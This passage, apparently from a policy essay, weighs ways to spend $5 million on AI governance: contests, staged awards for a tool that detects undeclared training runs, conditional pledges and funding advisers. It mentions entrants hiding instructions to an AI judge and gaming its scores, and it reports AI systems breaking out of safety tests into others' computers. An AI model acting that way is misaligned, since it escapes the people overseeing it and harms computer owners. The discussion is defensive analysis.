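| Independent oversight body | Check its draft rules on money and appointments | Whether it stays independent under pressure |
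| Legitimacy | None beforehand, though surveys could measure public opinion | Nearly everything |
| Consent of the United States and China | None | Everything |

A prize is useful when the contestant controls the result. Anyone can see whether a state has signed a treaty, but a contestant can't make it sign. Charles Levermore, similarly, couldn't produce votes in the Senate. If the result depends on governments, the money has to give them a reason to act.

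### Three ways to spend the money

The $5 million could pay for another ideas contest, for staged awards to teams building a verification tool, or for a pledge that depends on governments. The sums and times for AI projects in the table are rough estimates, and the sections below explain them:

| | Ideas contest | Staged awards | Conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A jury prefers one written design | A tool passes a test at each stage | Governments adopt a stated measure |
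| Judge | A panel of experts | Independent testers and paid attackers | An auditor |
| Likely time | 4 to 18 months | About two years | Two to five years, or never |
| Likely failure | No government uses the design | No tool passes, or no country admits one that does | Governments refuse, or would have acted anyway |
| Cost of that failure | $5 million and the losers' work | $1 million to $5 million, depending on the stage | About $300,000 if they refuse, or $5 million if they would have acted anyway |

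### An ideas contest

A contest that only asked how the world should govern AI would probably repeat the New Shape Prize's experience. It would produce more proposals to compete with the four models, the internet-style network and older ideas such as WAATER, a proposed agency for dangerous technologies that was on the New Shape shortlist. Governments already have to choose among competing plans, and a jury can't make that choice for them.

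A narrower question would be more useful. The September call describes an institution with three functions but does not specify who would pay for it, who would vote or what a threshold would measure. A sponsor could ask for a 20-page founding agreement, a budget and a list of the laws that three named countries would have to change. Officials from the countries that signed could help set the question, so that the winner would have at least some readers in government.

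The sponsor could do this for less than $5 million. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, invited research proposals on global institutions for governing advanced AI. It offered grants of $15,000 each, so the New Shape fund would have paid for 333. Two years earlier, the institute offered up to $100,000 in a contest for hopeful but plausible accounts of life with highly advanced AI in 2045. Entrants sent in timelines, stories and artwork, which may have helped people imagine such a world but contained little that negotiators could use. No government appears to have adopted a design from either programme.

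OpenAI tried something similar in 2023, when it gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI should follow. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and the teams had results in about eight months. The company could have adopted any of their methods without asking 193 governments. It set up a team to continue the work but didn't commit to following the public's decisions. So even a sponsor that controls the institution it wants to reform may be reluctant to hand over authority.

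The Global Challenges Foundation has covered AI in its risk reports, but it doesn't seem to have run a contest or funding call on institutions to govern AI.

Rethink Priorities doubts that very large cash rewards help and advises funders to concentrate on prestige and visibility. A $500,000 contest with a foreign minister on the jury might therefore work as well as a $5 million one, and the funder would lose a tenth as much if it failed.

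### Staged awards for a verification tool

Suppose countries agree to declare every AI training run above a certain size. An inspector then needs to know whether a data centre is running an undeclared one, but its owner refuses to reveal any code or data. The inspector could, for example, record the traffic between the chips. When thousands of chips train a large model, they exchange data constantly, in patterns that usually differ from those produced when a model answers users' questions.

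A sponsor could divide the $5 million like this:

- $1 million for ten teams, at $100,000 each, whose designs convince engineers that they might work
- $1.5 million for the three best teams to build prototypes
- $1.5 million for a tool that passes the full test
- $500,000 for attackers who find ways to hide a training run from it
- $500,000 for the test itself

If none of the ten designs deserved a prototype, the sponsor would have lost about $1 million. If the prototypes failed the full test, it would have spent between $3 million and $3.5 million but would still have the money for the main award.

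The organisers would run the full test on a rented group of chips, hiding prohibited training runs among permitted jobs. DARPA, the American agency behind the driverless race, used a similar method in its AI Cyber Challenge, planting flaws in software so that the judges knew the right answers. In the final in August 2025, the teams' AI systems found 77 per cent of the planted flaws, up from 37 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. The competition took two years and had $29.5 million in prizes, so a $5 million version would have to be much less ambitious.

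With 59 hidden runs, a tool that misses one run in 20 has a 0.95⁵⁹ chance, just under 5 per cent, of finding them all. If a tool does find them all, the sponsor can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 runs of that kind. If the test also includes 59 permitted runs, and every run takes an hour on 1,000 chips, it would use 118,000 chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $295,000, leaving some $200,000 for staff.

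But a government that wanted to cheat would look for a kind of run that the test had left out, so the attackers need their own budget. The sponsor could pay $25,000 for each of 20 new methods of hiding a run. The attackers could also use AI, since the leaders who signed the September call observed that AI systems were already exploiting vulnerabilities and getting into real systems without permission.

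The tool must also avoid false alarms. If 1,000 inspections a year included only two real violations, a tool that caught both but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent sites would produce about ten false alarms, so about five in six accusations would be wrong. It would still be useful if an alarm led to a closer inspection rather than directly to sanctions. Judges should therefore score both missed violations and false alarms, and diplomats should help decide how many false alarms a treaty could withstand.

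Even a good result from an hour on 1,000 chips would be only a rough guide to how the tool would perform in practice, because the largest data centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips and a training run can last for months. The tool might also have no customer, because no agreement yet exists for it to verify. Rethink Priorities estimates that large prizes typically attract two to ten times their value in private money, but investors are unlikely to put that much into a product that nobody has promised to buy.

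The sponsor could deal with this by promising to buy the tool. In an advance market commitment, a donor guarantees to buy a fixed quantity of a product at a fixed price. For example, the $1.5 million final award could become an order for 15 devices at $100,000 each, which the sponsor would lend to countries willing to try them. Donors used such a commitment to expand the supply of a pneumococcal vaccine, with promising results. But that vaccine already existed, and Rethink Priorities points out that nobody has tested whether the method can get people to invent something new.

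### A conditional pledge

The Paris Call is vague about incidents, so a donor could set a more specific goal. The donor could promise $5 million towards a permanent office for sharing reports of serious AI incidents if at least ten governments met three conditions by the end of 2028. They would have to sign an agreement to report incidents to one another within 72 hours, contribute $10 million between them, and pass a drill with an invented incident. The drill would stop governments from collecting the money without showing that their system works.

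Warren Buffett's pledge for the nuclear fuel bank had the same ratio of two public dollars for each private one. If an office of 20 people cost $4 million a year, $15 million would fund it for nearly four years, and the donor's share would cover 15 months of that.

Deciding which governments must take part is harder. If a pledge required both the United States and China, either could block it, but a channel without them would miss most of the companies building the most advanced systems. The donor could release half the money when any ten governments join and the other half when the United States or China does. American companies might also report directly, since several have already signed the Paris Call.

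If governments do nothing, the donor keeps the $5 million but loses what it spent on lawyers and negotiations, perhaps $300,000. It also can't use the $5 million for other work for two years, which matters more in a field that changes this quickly. A less obvious failure is to pay for something that governments would have done anyway. Suppose the channel has a 20 per cent chance of existing by the end of 2028 without the pledge and a 25 per cent chance with it. The donor then expects to pay 25 per cent of $5 million, or $1.25 million, for an extra 5 percentage points, which is $25 million for each channel that the pledge brings about. If the pledge raised the chance from 20 to 40 per cent, the figure would be $10 million. In general, a pledge of *S* that raises the chance from *a* to *b* costs *Sb*/(*b* − *a*) for each additional success.

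Some of that money would still do good, because it would pay for staff whether or not the pledge had persuaded anyone. But $5 million is trivial to the United States or China, so the pledge could hardly affect their decisions about sharing secrets. It would work better on smaller governments that already want a channel and are waiting for someone else to pay to set it up. The best time to make such an offer may be during Britain's G20 presidency, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement.

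### Is 18 months too long?

The New Shape Prize took 18 months from launch to award. If a contest on the same timetable opened in January 2027, it would announce its winners in July 2028, too late for the second Global Dialogue on 3 and 4 May 2027, a UN review of digital cooperation that September, and Guterres's deadline in November.

The situation entrants start from could change just as quickly. An AI contest launched in June 2025 would have begun before the UN panel or the Global Dialogue existed. By the award in December 2026, both were at work, two groups of governments had published their own demands, and AI systems had broken out of safety tests into other people's computers. A 2025 proposal for a scientific panel would have been judged after the UN's panel had already started work.

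A design's voting rule or cost-sharing formula would probably still make sense after 18 months, but a threshold based on the abilities of today's best model might not. Entrants could propose a procedure for revising thresholds instead of proposing fixed numbers.

A contest can also be much shorter. Edward Bok's peace prize went from announcement to winner in about six months, with 22,165 plans to judge. A sponsor could open a contest in mid-January, close it at the end of March and give the judges four weeks, in time for the May 2027 meeting. That would favour people who already had a plan, and it would leave no time for the careful testing that the New Shape finalists lacked. For an ideas contest these drawbacks are probably acceptable, because a good proposal has little value if it arrives after the meeting.

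The same haste would ruin the staged awards, because a tool that nobody has properly tried to break is worse than no tool. Two years may be fast enough. If governments take as long to negotiate an AI agreement as they usually take over treaties, a tool finished in early 2029 could still be ready before they need it.

### When AI can write and screen the entries

In 2017 a 9,250-word proposal took weeks of work. A language model can now draft one in minutes, including a budget and a list of legal obstacles, so a sponsor should expect more entries.

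If people keep entering until the average entry only earns back its cost, the number of entries is roughly the prize fund divided by the cost of an entry. If each entry costs $1,850, a $5 million fund supports about 2,700 entries, which is about how many the New Shape Prize received. At $20 each, it supports 250,000. Far fewer than 250,000 people would hear of the contest, but under the New Shape rules one person could submit thousands of proposals. Reading 250,000 full-length entries at 250 words a minute would take one person about 74 years of full-time work.

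AI can also read the entries. If each came to about 12,500 tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge by), reading them all once at $2 per million tokens would cost about $6,250. A model could also check the arithmetic, and would very likely have caught the hundredfold errors in Natalie Samarasinghe's winning entry. It could group similar proposals so that the judges read one example of each idea instead of 4,000 versions of it.

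Relying on a language model to choose the winners would be much riskier. Entrants could have the same model score their drafts, then revise them until the score stopped rising. The contest would then reward proposals that score well with the model, which would not necessarily work in practice. Some entrants might hide instructions to the model in their text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models could recognise their own writing and tended to rate it more highly, which would put people who write their own entries at a disadvantage.

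Repeated scoring by one model doesn't solve this. Averaging the scores of 14 human readers removes much of the noise, because different people make different mistakes. Averaging 14 scores from one model helps less, because they tend to repeat the same mistakes. Using several models from different companies would be better, though they were trained on much of the same text and may share some mistakes.

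A sponsor could limit everyone to one entry, ask for a deposit that it returns to serious entrants, and question the finalists in person, as the New Shape jury did. It could also publish AI-written designs at the start and tell entrants to beat them. This would be a fairly severe test, but the sponsor shouldn't pay $600,000 for a merely competent design if a model can produce one for a few dollars.

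An AI model can't talk privately with the officials who would have to approve a plan. The contest could ask entrants for evidence that they have done so, such as comments from two foreign ministries on a draft. This would again help well-connected entrants, many of whom don't need a prize to be heard.

A flood of entries would be less of a problem for the staged awards, because the software is judged on whether it finds the hidden training runs, no matter who or what wrote it. Testing a failed tool uses some machine time but doesn't take up jurors' attention. AI also lets a team of three people attempt what might once have needed 30. Prize money for written plans therefore achieves less as AI improves, but it may achieve more if it goes to working tools.

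### Staff, diplomacy or research instead

Komaitis argues that too few institutions have the technical ability to understand and challenge the most advanced AI, so governments depend on evidence from the companies they want to regulate. On this view, evaluators are scarcer than designs or tools. At $200,000 a year each, $5 million would employ 25 evaluators for one year, or five for five years. They could start within months, without waiting for a contest to end or a treaty to take effect.

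A gift of $5 million could also help the UN's expert panel. Divided equally among its 40 members, it would give each $125,000, enough to pay a research assistant for a year. This might matter most to members from universities without large AI laboratories. The panel would have to disclose the gifts and prevent the donor from influencing its conclusions, particularly if the donor's fortune came from AI.

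Diplomacy may be the most neglected of these uses. In October the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to lead the second Global Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that, besides holding the meeting, their job includes consultations among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance in time for the September 2027 review. Their predecessors had found that states still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and a small diplomatic service, so a few advisers could make a real difference there. Employing six for a year would cost $1.2 million.

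Many other small countries face the same problem. The Global argues that countries unlikely ever to host a leading AI laboratory face pressure to choose between models built by others, and that regional cooperation could give them more of a say. The leaders who met in Barbados in November urged foundations, among others, to invest in AI capacity in the global South, and participants proposed regional pools of chips. The New Shape fund could do more by paying for people who know how to use chips than by buying the chips themselves. At $30,000 per chip, it would buy only 166, with almost nothing left for electricity.

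The donor pays for all this whether or not anything comes of it, a drawback that prizes were meant to avoid. Advisers can spend a year preparing a text that one large country then quickly rejects. The spending also strengthens the Senate's old complaint about private money in foreign policy, since a donor who pays a diplomat's advisers has more influence than one who gives a medal to an essayist. A donor could reduce this problem by giving the money to a fund that several governments control and letting the ambassadors choose their own staff.

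Both of these problems are smaller in research on verification. The next team can still learn from a failed experiment what not to try, and publishing the results gives every government the same information. Ordinary grants may be better than staged awards for early-stage methods, because small university groups can rarely afford to build a prototype in the hope of being paid later. A sponsor could spend the first $1 million on such grants and announce a test only once someone has shown that the basic idea works.
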